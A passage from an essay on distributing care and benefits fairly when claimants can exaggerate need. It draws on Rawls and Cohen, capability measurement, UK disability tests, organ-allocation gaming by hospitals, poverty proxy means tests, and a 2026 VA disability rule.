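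Cohen objected to the idea that justice has to be easy to check. The dispute began with Rawls, who allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off, including high salaries that encourage talented people to work harder. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, Cohen argued that people committed to justice wouldn't demand such salaries, although someone who found a job unusually unpleasant could fairly ask for more. The philosopher Andrew Williams replied that nobody can verify whether people meet this standard. A surgeon may say that she needs double pay because night shifts are unbearable for her, but others can't tell whether that is true or she just wants the money. Williams thought that principles of justice should be public, meaning that people can tell whether others are following them.

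Much like Ben, the surgeon has private information about a burden and gains by overstating it. Cohen answered, in effect, that if she is lying, she is taking more than her fair share, whether or not anyone can find out. He distinguished principles of justice from rules of regulation, which a society adopts because they work well. A society may have excellent reasons to choose a rule that people can check, but on Cohen's view those reasons don't determine what justice is.

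Defenders of Rawls have not accepted this. *Justice, Incentive and Constructivism* discusses a response suggested by Cohen's arguments, which it calls the "alien factors reply". The name fits the complaint that Rawls lets considerations foreign to justice, such as publicity, shape the principles of justice. The paper rejects that reply, and with it Cohen's broader attack on constructivism, the method of working out principles of justice by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions.

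*Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) partly defends Rawls's side. It argues that some duties of justice bind a person only if others do their part. That would give publicity a role within justice, because people who can't tell what others are doing can't tell whether those duties apply to them. But the paper also holds that some duties don't depend on reciprocity, because people owe them to third parties too. In the home-care example, Ben's false 10 may weaken any duty of honesty that Cleo owes to him, but not any that she owes to Ana, who told the truth and loses more hours if Cleo copies him.

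For the agency, the choice between Rawls and Cohen matters most when a real need is hidden. Suppose Ana has pain that no nurse can detect, and the best rule that everyone can check gives her 4 hours. If the public rule settles what justice requires, she has no complaint. On Cohen's view, the agency may be right to use the rule, but Ana still gets less than her fair share. Cohen's description seems more accurate. If a reliable test invented next year confirmed her pain, most people would conclude that she should have had more hours all along. A follower of Rawls could answer that the test would change which public rules were possible, and so what she could claim, but her claim would then depend oddly on what medical equipment exists.

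Ease of checking is therefore a good reason to choose one rule over another, but not to change one's view of what welfare is.

### The same nurse working for a preference theorist

If that is right, a planner who believes that welfare is preference satisfaction can send the nurse just as an objective-list planner can, and treat what she sees as evidence of how much people want help.

This reverses Hausman's evidential view, because the planner uses a person's condition as evidence of how strong their preferences are. Even someone who agrees with *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* that preference satisfaction constitutes welfare can estimate preferences from how well a person manages buttons and sleeves.

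The estimate will be wrong about some individuals. Suppose that among people who can't wash or dress themselves, half want help with a strength of 6 and half with a strength of 2, and the planner can't tell which group Ana belongs to. The total benefit rises in proportion to each weight, so the planner gets the highest expected total by using the average, which is 4. Ana gets 8 hours again. If her true weight is 6, she should have had 9 hours, and the total benefit is 0.13 lower than it could have been. If it is 2, she should have had 6 hours, and the loss is 0.24. Ben's false report of 10 caused a loss of 3.19. With these numbers, a preference planner does far better by ignoring differences in how much people want help than by asking about them and believing the answers.

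The planner still needs a source for the average. Sarch's objection to Hausman and McPherson has a counterpart here, because someone must show that trouble with dressing is reliable evidence of wanting help. The agency could ask former clients or people in other towns, whose answers won't affect their own hours. It would then rely on testimony from people with no reason to exaggerate. This is an improvement, although these people may differ from current clients in ways that matter.

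Inconsistent preferences are a further difficulty. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that people's preferences depart from rational choice theory in ways that cast doubt on Hausman and McPherson's position, and that this position doesn't justify "purifying" preferences by removing the anomalies. If a client's choices vary with the wording of the question, the state of his shirt may be a steadier guide to what he needs than his choices are. But the care agency would be using other people's similarly erratic choices to decide how much the shirt should count.

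A preference planner would also respond to refusals differently from an objective-list planner. If Ana can't dress herself and says she would rather struggle alone than have a stranger in the bathroom, the preference planner can usually believe her, because she has nothing to gain by refusing help she wants. A planner who counts being dressed as good for her whether or not she wants it has to decide whether to impose it, which raises the problem of paternalism.

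In the home-care example, resistance to exaggeration comes entirely from the measurement. If the agency relies on clients' own reports, Ben's false 10 does the same damage whether he is rating how much he wants help or how much trouble he has dressing. If the agency relies on an accurate nurse, the total stays at 9.70 under either objective.

The list itself can also remove a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ben appeals, saying that he can dress himself but minds his evenings alone far more than other people in his condition do. Under a preference standard, this claim is relevant and may be true. The agency can refuse to consider it only because it can't check, and it has to accept that it will sometimes turn away people with a good case. If the list contains only washing and dressing, the claim is irrelevant even if true, so Ben gains nothing by making it up. This protection lasts only while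 the list stays short, because once the agency adds companionship, the nurse has to ask Ben how lonely he is.

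## Capability objectives and the problem of observing what people could do

A planner with a short objective list can often see whether people are eating, washing and dressing, but one with a capability objective also has to know whether people who aren't doing these things could. In Sen's example, one person is fasting and another is starving. A doctor who weighed them and tested their blood would get the same results for both, but only the starving person is unable to eat.

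Sen suggests two ways of describing what the starving person lacks. The first is to count the options people have as well as the option they take. Someone who would choose way of life A anyway has arguably lost something if she can no longer choose B, C or D, even though her life goes on as before. The second is to describe the functioning more fully, so that going without food when food is available counts as a different functioning from going without when it isn't. Even with the fuller description, the planner has to find out whether food was available.

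Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, gives a practical reason for preferring capabilities: a government can't force people to be healthy, to play or to love, but it can give them the opportunity. However, a planner who counts opportunities has to rely more on claimants' testimony. A nurse can see that Ben hasn't cooked, but whether he could have depends on what would have happened if he had tried, and he usually knows more about that than she does.

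### Ben says he cannot cook

Suppose the agency counts the ability to make a hot meal, and would raise Ben's weight from 1 to 2 if he lacked it. Ben can cook but dislikes it, so he lives on sandwiches and tells the nurse that he can't manage a pan. If she believes him, he gets 3 hours and 26 minutes instead of 2 hours, and the true total benefit falls from 9.70 to 9.47. But if he really can't manage a pan and she doesn't believe him, the total is 0.31 lower than it could have been, so she can't avoid losses by always believing such claims or by always doubting them.

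She could ask him to fry an egg while she watches. If he succeeds, she knows he can do it at least once, but if he drops the pan, she learns very little, because he might be pretending. A demonstration can therefore refute a claim of inability much more easily than confirm one. A swollen wrist would support his claim, but some people who honestly say they can't cook are exhausted, which is harder to see.

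British officials have had to make this judgement for decades. One way to qualify for Disability Living Allowance, an older benefit, was to be too severely disabled to prepare a cooked main meal, given the ingredients. It didn't matter whether the claimant ever needed to cook. In a 2003 ruling quoted in *R(DLA) 2/05* (2005), Lord Hoffmann called this "a notional test, a thought-experiment" for calibrating the severity of a disability.

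Social Security Scotland's *Adult Disability Payment decision making guide* gives the example of John, who has dyslexia and has always lived with his parents. His mother does all the cooking. John reports that he could make a simple meal but has never learnt, and officials must judge what he could do "were he to cook". His honest report makes this easy, but if he had said he could not cook, nothing in his daily routine would have contradicted him.

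Tests like these leave out some real obstacles. *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) uses a distinction from Martha Nussbaum, who, like Sen, pioneered the capability approach. Internal capability depends on the person, while combined capability also requires suitable external conditions. A man with strong hands but no working cooker has the internal capability to cook but not the combined capability. Assuming that claimants have ingredients leaves officials with less to check, but it also moves the test away from Sen's idea of a real opportunity.

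Low motivation makes it hard to distinguish being unable from being unwilling. *PIP assessment guide part 2*, which covers the UK's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), describes a severely depressed person who is physically able to prepare food but needs prompting from someone else. PIP gives points for needing prompting, which seems right, but Ben could claim to need it too, and the nurse couldn't check by examining his hands. Some assessors don't see the claimant. In the Upper Tribunal's *Wood v SSWP (PIP)* (2026), the evidence included a telephone assessment in which a practitioner recorded that the appellant could peel, chop and use an oven at waist height.

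### Functionings, resources and questionnaires

Most researchers trying to measure capabilities have measured functionings instead, according to Al-Janabi. For example, they may treat a past assault as a sign that a person is unable to avoid bodily harm. This can work well for large groups. Sen compared the living standards of women and men in India using death rates, illness, undernourishment and the use of medical services. These data were easier to get than records of who ate what within each family. Few girls choose to be undernourished, so higher rates among girls than boys are good evidence that girls have fewer opportunities.

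What people do is a less reliable substitute for what they can do when assessing individuals. Al-Janabi asked relatives of people who had had meningitis what they themselves were able to do, and what they actually did, in five areas of life. Across 943 people, the two answers matched in 86% of cases. In 12%, people said they could do more than they did, and in 2% they said, illogically, that they did more than they could. About a third of those who answered every question said they could do more than they did in at least one area.

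These gaps were more common among people in poor health, whom a care agency mostly deals with. For independence, 14.7% of them reported a gap, compared with 5.4% of people in full health. Al-Janabi did not ask for reasons, so some may have chosen to do less while others felt circumstances held them back. Putting the two questions side by side may also have encouraged people to give different answers.

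None of these respondents stood to gain by doing less. If the care agency treats not cooking as evidence that someone can't cook, Ben only has to stop cooking. He doesn't have to lie, and since he dislikes cooking, he gives up little. This method relies least on what claimants say when a nurse observes them directly, but they can still change how they behave in front of her.

Another method is to count a person's resources and adjust for known obstacles. Sen recounts an early example from the eighteenth century, when the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, in his work on food statistics, set different ratios of meat and vegetables for soldiers and for people in Paris. A care agency might similarly start with a client's income and housing, then adjust for wheelchair use or a flat without a lift.

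Bank statements, housing records and medical tests could supply most of this information. Ben could hide savings or persuade a doctor to certify an impairment, but he would gain nothing by living on sandwiches. The main weakness is that the agency can adjust only for obstacles it knows about. It would overestimate how much nourishment a client with an undiagnosed parasitic disease could get from her food. It would also have to use averages, although two people with the same arthritis diagnosis may differ greatly in what they can do with their hands.

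A questionnaire can reveal obstacles that no record shows. One of the best developed is ICECAP-A, which covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. According to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, its questions use the phrases "I am able to…" and "I can have", and each has four possible answers. Its designers intended it for economic evaluation, such as comparing the benefits of two treatments, where respondents usually have little to gain from a particular answer. If an agency used it to allocate care, Ben could choose the lowest level on all five questions, and the agency would have no evidence except his answers.

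People who try to answer the questions honestly can usually do so. Al-Janabi and colleagues asked 34 people to think aloud as they completed ICECAP-A, and found errors in 6 of the 170 answers and visible difficulty in another 10. One man said he could be independent and could cook, wash and iron, though he hated being the cook. His circumstances resemble Ben's, but he reported full independence.

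Others understood "can" differently. One man wondered whether "can have" love and friendship meant being worthy of them, then answered according to how much he actually had. Some people thought about their present capacity and others about their future potential, which would tend to produce higher scores. The researchers recommended clearer guidance on timeframes and on which constraints to consider. The Chinese version of ICECAP-A used in *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* has a short introduction explaining that capability depends on health, work, family finances and social relationships. That should make honest answers easier to compare, but it can't prevent exaggeration.

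### What thresholds do to the incentive

A capability planner often aims to bring everyone up to some minimum, so the rule may depend on whether a person falls below a threshold. Suppose the agency asks about ten daily tasks. Ana can't do eight of them, and Ben and Cleo each can't do two. Under a graded rule, each client's weight is half the number of tasks they say they can't do, which gives the usual 4, 1 and 1. Under a threshold rule, the weight is 4 for anyone who can't do at least five tasks and 1 for everyone else. If Ana and Cleo answer honestly, Ben's hours depend on his answer like this:

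| Tasks Ben says he can't do | Graded rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 2 h | 2 h |
| 4 | 3 h 26 min | 2 h |
| 5 | 4 h | 5 h 20 min |
| 10 | 6 h | 5 h 20 min |

With a threshold, Ben gains nothing by claiming he can't do ten tasks instead of five, whereas the graded rule would give him two more hours. But the temptation to exaggerate is much stronger just short of the threshold. Someone who can't do four tasks would gain 3 hours and 20 minutes by claiming a fifth, compared with 34 minutes under the graded rule. One extra task is also easy to lie about, since the person may be able to do some task only on good days.

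PIP scores each activity in steps and applies thresholds to the total. For preparing food, Law Centre NI's *Understanding the Daily Living and Mobility Activities* (2026) lists 2 points for needing an aid, a microwave or prompting, 4 for needing supervision or assistance, and 8 for being unable to prepare and cook food. Turn2us' *Preparing food*, a guide for claimants, explains that these points are added to those for other daily activities. A total of 8 points qualifies a claimant for the standard payment, and 12 for the enhanced one.

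In *Wood*, officials had awarded 9 points for daily living, including 2 for cooking. Another claimant with the same scores who falsely claimed to need supervision to cook would get 11 points and no more money. Falsely claiming to be unable to cook at all would bring the total to 15, which is above the threshold for the enhanced payment, so only the larger exaggeration would be worthwhile. PIP's definitions limit exaggeration a little. "Cook" means heating food at or above waist height, so a claimant can't qualify just by being unable to bend down to an oven.

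### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

People's reports and their observed condition can also differ widely when nobody is lying. Sen (2002), in *Health*, compared life expectancy and reported illness across Indian states. Kerala had the highest life expectancy, about 74 years, and by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had low life expectancy, poor medical facilities and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Compared disease by disease, rates of reported illness were even higher in the United States than in Kerala.

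Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better health care are more likely to recognise an illness, while people who have always lived with a treatable condition may regard it as normal. Some of Kerala's excess in reported illness could be real, because people who survive infections live long enough to develop chronic diseases. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when Sen compared people of the same age.

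Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, challenged this pessimism. In national surveys of India, people with no education reported more illness than the most educated people did, as one would expect if disadvantaged people are sicker and notice it. This is good evidence against dismissing self-reports altogether, but it doesn't refute Sen's comparison. Better clinics could make everyone in Kerala more aware of illness even if poorer people within each state were still sicker than their neighbours.

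Later work suggests that self-reports of health contain real information but miss a lot. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's answers with their diagnostic tests and found that self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so people may not know they have it. In Mukhopadhyay's study of older Indians, 24.4% of the richest fifth and 26.4% of the poorest fifth reported poor health. The gap became much clearer after adjusting for age, education and cognitive ability, which suggests that the older poor were rating their health too favourably.

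A planner who funded clinics according to reported illness could therefore give Kerala more than Bihar, and a test for dishonesty would not detect the problem. Testing people's blood pressure and lungs would help, but for pain Sen gives priority to the person's own account.

People can make the same kind of sincere error when answering capability questions, because they judge what they could do by what they have known. The man who hated being the cook was 77 and had to sit down for five minutes every half hour, but he reported no mobility problems on a separate health questionnaire. He said other people his age were worse off and he had "no complaints whatsoever".

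### Nussbaum and Sen on who writes the list

A capability planner also has to decide which capabilities count. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten, including bodily health, reasoning and play, and thinks every government should try to secure them. As *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains, she prefers a list that is the same everywhere, while Sen prefers one drawn up for a particular context. He wants the people affected to choose the capabilities through public discussion.

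When Ben and Cleo campaigned to add a point for isolation, Ana lost two hours of care. They would find it harder to change a list that was fixed before they applied. But a fixed list would not prevent all lobbying, because Nussbaum's items are broad and each society has to work out the details. Her list includes affiliation, so Ben and Cleo could argue that it already covered isolation and try to influence how much weight the agency gave it.

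Sen's approach gives affected people more say, and they may know things that a philosopher or an official doesn't. A client in a wheelchair might explain that getting out of the flat matters more to her than cooking. Even carefully chosen items may not suit another country. The Chinese version of ICECAP-A, for example, replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness". However, Ben can speak at the same meeting as this client, and Ana may be too ill to attend.

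Lobbying over weights matters less when one person is worse off than another in some respects and better off in none. Suppose Ana can't wash, dress or cook, Ben can't cook, and Cleo can't visit friends. Ana is worse off than Ben whatever positive weights the agency uses. Whether Ben is worse off than Cleo depends on the weights, and Sen is content to leave some comparisons like this undecided. But an agency with exactly 12 hours of care to distribute has to decide, and it also has to determine how much more care Ana should get.

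The agency could ask people who aren't claiming anything. Sen cites a study of poverty in Britain by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, who used extensive questionnaires to ask people what they considered necessary and got fairly uniform answers. A random sample of the public would be harder for Ben to influence than a meeting of clients. But people who have never needed care may not think of being able to wash without a stranger in the room.

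## What happened when institutions replaced claims with indicators

Transplant networks and governments have tried for decades to judge need by indicators such as blood tests and household possessions. Doctors often reported on transplant patients, and local officials often recorded the circumstances of poor families, so these intermediaries did some of the exaggerating on claimants' behalf.

### Liver patients in intensive care

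In March 2002, the national transplant network in the United States changed its rules for allocating livers. More than 2,000 people a year were dying there while waiting for one. The old rules aimed to help the sickest first by placing patients in intensive care ahead of everyone else on the local list. But each hospital decided which of its patients to put in intensive care. According to the Chicago Tribune, some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard a liver was available. Medicare, a public health insurer, eventually fined the university $2 million.

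The new rules ignored intensive care and ranked most patients by a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses three blood tests:

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine and bilirubin are waste products that build up when the kidneys and liver fail, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A higher score means the patient is more likely to die soon without a transplant.

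The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24% in the year before the change to 13% in the year after it, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker in the later year. To find out why, Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* compared areas that had one transplant centre with areas that had several. Most livers stayed in the area where the donor died, so a centre with no local competitor had little to gain from moving its patients up the list, but a centre with competitors could lose livers to them if it kept its healthier patients out of intensive care.

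| | Year before the change | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those recipients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score of those recipients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Intensive-care use fell most in areas where centres competed. Before the change, intensive-care patients there had also been healthier than intensive-care patients elsewhere, but afterwards the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that competing centres had used intensive care to gain priority.

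Yet Snyder found no sign that the practice had sent livers to the wrong people. Recipients in competitive areas did not become sicker after the reform relative to recipients elsewhere, as they should have if livers had been misdirected. At the upper end of one estimate, each additional centre was associated with a rise of 0.66 MELD points, which Snyder equates to about 0.3% in one-year survival. Each centre probably moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the exaggerations roughly cancelled out. Uniform exaggeration would have done no harm among Ana, Ben and Cleo either, although in the liver system it still wasted intensive-care beds.

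A patient at an unusually scrupulous hospital might have lost a liver to someone healthier without much effect on these averages. Snyder also cautions that the number of centres in an area isn't random, so the comparison can't prove that competition caused the manipulation.

### Women's creatinine and false reports of dialysis

The blood tests were harder to manipulate, but the score disadvantaged women. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have the same creatinine level as a man whose kidneys work better. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, a German study, shows that among recipients not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL), although their kidneys filtered less blood (52 against 69 mL a minute).

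Correcting for sex raised the women's creatinine figure to 1.19. MELD treats any value below 1 as 1, so a woman with a reading of 0.94 gets no points for creatinine. A reading of 1.19 would give her 9.57 × ln 1.19, or about 1.7 points.

According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, studies have found that women's odds of dying on the liver transplant waiting list are 30% higher than men's. Women's transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD and 14% lower afterwards. MELD's use of creatinine can't explain the whole gap in transplant rates, since part of it existed before the score was introduced.

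The United States adopted a corrected score, MELD 3.0, in July 2023, 21 years after the original. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* explains that the new score gives women 1.3 extra points, adds albumin, a blood protein, and limits the effect of very high creatinine. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* found that average 180-day survival on the waiting list was lower for both sexes under the new score than under the previous one. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so the correction may still have helped, but these early results give no sign that women on the list were surviving longer.

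Doctors could also raise a patient's MELD score without altering blood samples, by falsely reporting dialysis. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the formula sets creatinine at 4 for patients who receive it. That adds 9.57 × ln 4, or 13.3 points, compared with a reading of 1. In 2012 German investigators found that doctors in Göttingen had reported dialysis that their patients had not received.

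### Heart patients on balloon pumps

In October 2018 the US transplant network replaced its three priority tiers for heart patients with six statuses, of which status 1 is the most urgent. A patient's status depended largely on the treatment they were receiving, and for some treatments the hospital also had to show that the patient was in cardiogenic shock, meaning that the heart was pumping too little blood. An intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help a failing heart, could put a patient in status 2. Treatment seemed a reasonable indicator of urgency because doctors mostly use such devices on very sick people, but the doctors who choose the treatment also want their patient to get a heart.

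Hospitals listed more than 25% of new candidates in the top two statuses, compared with only about 6% expected if treatment had stayed the same. Parker, Chung and colleagues, in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared about 1,600 candidates listed before the change with a similar number listed after it. The share with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, while the share on low doses of heart-stimulating drugs fell by 18 points. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found a much larger increase in pumps over a longer period. Among high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, the share with balloon pumps rose from 12% in 2014–2018 to 42% in 2019–2023.

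After the rules changed, transplant centres increased their use of temporary mechanical support, which includes balloon pumps, from 25.4% to 42.6% of patients admitted with worsening heart failure and shock. In cardiac intensive-care units at hospitals that don't perform transplants, use stayed at about 24%. It should have risen there too if doctors had come to think better of the pumps. The groups were small, with fewer than 130 admissions to transplant centres in each period, but the contrast suggests that the new rules affected treatment.

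When a hospital inserts a pump to gain priority and reports it, the report is accurate, but the patient is exposed to the pump's risks, such as bleeding. This resembles Ana skipping physiotherapy to keep her hours more than Ben's false 10, because the reward changes the patient's treatment. Some doctors probably thought the pump was the best treatment anyway.

The change may still have saved lives. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7% among the high-urgency patients it studied, while survival three years after a transplant hardly changed. But these patients also spent less time at risk of dying on the list, because their wait fell from 71 days to 19. The death rate in the urgent tiers would also fall if hospitals moved healthier patients into them, whether or not anyone was better off.

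Hospitals could also ask for an exception by arguing that a patient's case was as urgent as those that met the standard criteria. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules, had expected fewer such requests once there were more tiers, according to its *Guidance and policy clarifications addressing adult heart allocation policy* (2020). Instead, the share of candidates listed by exception rose from 1.7% to 13.8% in Parker and colleagues' comparison.

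### The heart rules in 2026

The network has since made balloon pumps count for less on their own. Under OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), which took effect in September 2025, a hospital normally has to show that heart-stimulating drugs failed to stabilise a patient before a pump can qualify that patient for status 2. The patient must also have had low blood pressure, low blood flow and high pressure in the vessels of the lungs within one 24-hour period. Before the change, patients with pumps made up nearly 45% of additions to status 2, although they died less often than others in that tier. After public comments, the network made an allowance for patients who develop dangerous heart rhythms from the drugs.

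A hospital can't produce low blood pressure as easily as it can insert a pump. But it still chooses when to take the measurements, and it now has a reason to try high doses of the drugs first.

Hospitals had also responded sharply to an earlier change, in October 2022, when the network began requiring stricter evidence to keep a patient in some of the statuses. OPTN's *2 year monitoring report of amend status extension requirements* (2025) found that extensions under the affected criteria fell by nearly half. Hospitals submitted 699 extension forms for blood clots in implanted heart pumps before the change and 3 afterwards. Clots can't have become that much rarer. Some of the earlier forms may have described minor problems, but hospitals may also have moved patients to other criteria, or the new requirement may have excluded people who needed the extension.

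Exceptions are still easy to obtain. A hospital's request takes effect immediately, and a regional board reviews it afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,508 patients with exception requests between October 2018 and May 2025, 38% of everyone added to the list. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. About 26% of the patients received a heart before the board had received the paperwork, including 174 whose requests the board later denied.

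Ahn and colleagues could trace 163 of these transplants, and the hospitals could have offered those hearts to 11,374 other candidates. That count overstates the harm, since each heart could have gone to only one of them. Still, some patients gained much higher priority. Of the 86 who received hearts while in status 2 on requests that boards later denied, 67 would otherwise have been in status 4 or 6.

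Since May 2019, a national board has reviewed non-standard exception requests for livers before they take effect. According to Ahn and colleagues, decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list. They recommend the same kind of review for hearts, and note that only 1.1% of heart patients died or became too sick for a transplant before a review board received their request. This figure may understate the danger of delay, because the heart patients already had the higher priority during that time and a quarter of them got a heart.

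A high approval rate doesn't show whether the requests were justified. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, checked them against the US-Candidate Risk Score, which estimates the risk of death on a 50-point scale using laboratory values and some devices. In status 1, 33% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the standard criteria. In status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. In status 3, however, patients with exceptions had a higher median score than the others (38 against 26), so some exceptions seem to have corrected mistakes in the standard rules.

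*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* is more favourable to exceptions. Patients with exceptions in statuses 1 and 2 died less often than others in the same status, but far more often than patients in lower ones, so the paper concluded that their status was roughly right. The two studies are compatible, because a group can belong in status 2 on average and still include many people who don't. Hospitals may also request exceptions for patients who are hard to match with a donor, such as those with blood type O, and a score that predicts death doesn't measure that disadvantage.

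In October 2026 researchers proposed ranking heart patients by a newer version of the risk score. According to HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026), the first patient in line for a heart would have a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the current system. UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts* reports that the new version counts balloon pumps, which the version Fatma and colleagues used left out. If pumps add points, hospitals will again have a reason to insert them. The score may partly allow for this, because the researchers built it with data from patients listed since 2019, when pumps already gave patients priority.

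### Poverty scores in Colombia, Mexico and Indonesia

Many governments use proxy means tests, which judge households by things such as housing and possessions instead of income, as the asset test in the Indonesian villages did. Colombia used one for programmes that included subsidised health insurance. Local officials arranged interviews, a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and households that scored below 47 could qualify.

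In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) counted the households at each score. With honest records, about as many households should score just above the cut-off as just below it, and at first they did. After the central government released the formula to local officials, the number of households dropped sharply at the cut-off, with too many just below it and too few just above.

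Households could have lied in their interviews, but most would have needed the formula to know which lies would bring them just under 47. The timing suggests that officials who had the formula changed answers or scores. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, as one would expect if politicians were using benefits to win votes. It was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers. The method can't show which households had false scores, or how poor those households really were.

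In Mexico, urban applicants for cash payments from the Oportunidades programme described their own homes and possessions, and officials later visited to check. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compared the applications with what the officials found. Many applicants had failed to mention things they owned, such as cars and telephones. But many had also claimed to have a toilet, running water or a concrete floor when they did not, even though this could only reduce their chance of getting help.

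Martinelli and Parker attribute these answers to embarrassment. An official who assumed that every applicant exaggerated would have been wrong about many of them. Home visits could help people too ashamed to describe how they lived. The visits were still an imperfect check, because a family can move a television to a neighbour's house more easily than it can hide a concrete floor.

People might also change what they own to look poor. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. Indonesia's government was collecting information on 25 million households to decide who should get help. In randomly chosen provinces, it added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference later faded. Television sales and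 actual SIM card ownership did not change.

The questions seem to have led some people to hide their televisions from interviewers for a while, but not to go without them. This is reassuring about the harm asset tests do, although households did not know how much either item would count. A family that knew it would lose several years of payments for owning a television might behave differently.

### Rating veterans with or without their medication

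A 2025 court ruling, Ingram v. Collins, required the VA, the US veterans' department, to disregard the benefit of medication when rating a disability, which means estimating how disabled a veteran would be without it. The VA objected that this was hypothetical. According to Military Times' *Vets to VA* (2026), it also said it would have to reconsider 350,000 claims and pay for disability that veterans were not experiencing.

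On 17 February 2026 the VA published a rule that took the opposite approach. If treatment reduced a veteran's disability, the examiner had to base the rating on the reduced level. This was easier to check because an examiner can observe how a veteran functions on medication, whereas the court's standard, like a capability objective, depends on what would happen in other circumstances.

But a veteran can change what the examiner sees by stopping the medication. Andrew Tangen, who leads an association of veterans' service officers, described a veteran with a history of suicide attempts whose rating could fall from 100% to about 30% if medication improved his symptoms (Nieberg and Schogol, *Concern and confusion erupt over new VA disability rule*, 2026). A veteran who stopped treatment to avoid such a cut would have real symptoms, as Ana would if she skipped physiotherapy. One lawyer who sued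 over the rule called this a "perverse incentive" to forgo treatment (Military Times, *VA halts implementation of controversial disability rating rule following backlash*, 2026).

Paralyzed Veterans of America had a different objection. By the same reasoning, it argued, the VA could treat veterans with spinal injuries as less disabled because they can get around in wheelchairs. This objection would stand even if no veteran ever changed their treatment, because it is about whether the payment is for the injury itself or for the difficulty that remains after treatment. An examiner can't settle that by observing the veteran more carefully.

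Two days after publishing the rule, the VA promised not to enforce it. Nearly 20,000 people and groups commented, and the VA announced it would formally rescind the rule on 27 February, according to Military Times' *VA to formally rescind controversial disability ratings rule* (2026). Its appeal against the Ingram ruling continued. The rule did not last long enough to show whether veterans would have given up treatment. VA officials said the rule only formalised a practice dating from 1958. If so, some veterans may have faced the same temptation for decades, although courts had been restricting the practice since 2012.

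### What made indicators hard to manipulate

Indicators were hardest to manipulate when the people who stood to gain, including doctors and officials as well as claimants, could not produce them. An official can check whether a patient is in intensive care as easily as check a bilirubin level, but a hospital can give an intensive care bed to whomever it likes and can't easily change a patient's bilirubin. Difficulty and risk alone did not prevent manipulation. Balloon pumps are invasive, but hospitals used more of them because doing so gave patients a better chance of receiving a heart.

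People also have less reason to answer falsely when no single answer is worth much. Colombia's cut-off, like the care agency's threshold, made one more false answer very valuable to households that had just missed qualifying. In Indonesia, a television was one item among many, and the value of a false answer about it was uncertain.

Checks are more useful before help is given, especially when it can't be taken back. Mexico could stop paying a family after a visit, but a board that reviews heart transplants can't give the heart to the next person in line if it denies the request after the operation.

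Keeping the formula secret can also help prevent manipulation, but it conflicts with Rawls's idea that citizens should be able to check whether they have received their due. In Colombia, manipulation began when the people who controlled the records learned how to calculate the score. The government could have published the formula so that families could check their scores, and had someone other than local officials collect the answers to keep the records away from politicians who could gain votes by changing them.

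## When discounting a person's testimony is paternalistic

An agency that relies on blood tests or home visits gives less weight to what people say about their own lives. Whether this is paternalistic depends on what the agency does with a person's account, and why.

Suppose Ben says that his pain is 10 out of 10 and that he badly wants company in the evenings. The agency may doubt his report and put his pain nearer 3. It may believe everything he says but not count his wish for company, because it pays only for help with washing and dressing. Or it may take no view on his honesty but demand proof, refusing him extra hours until a nurse has examined him. In each case it discounts his testimony, but his grounds for complaint would differ.

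### Three accounts of paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will promote the other's good.

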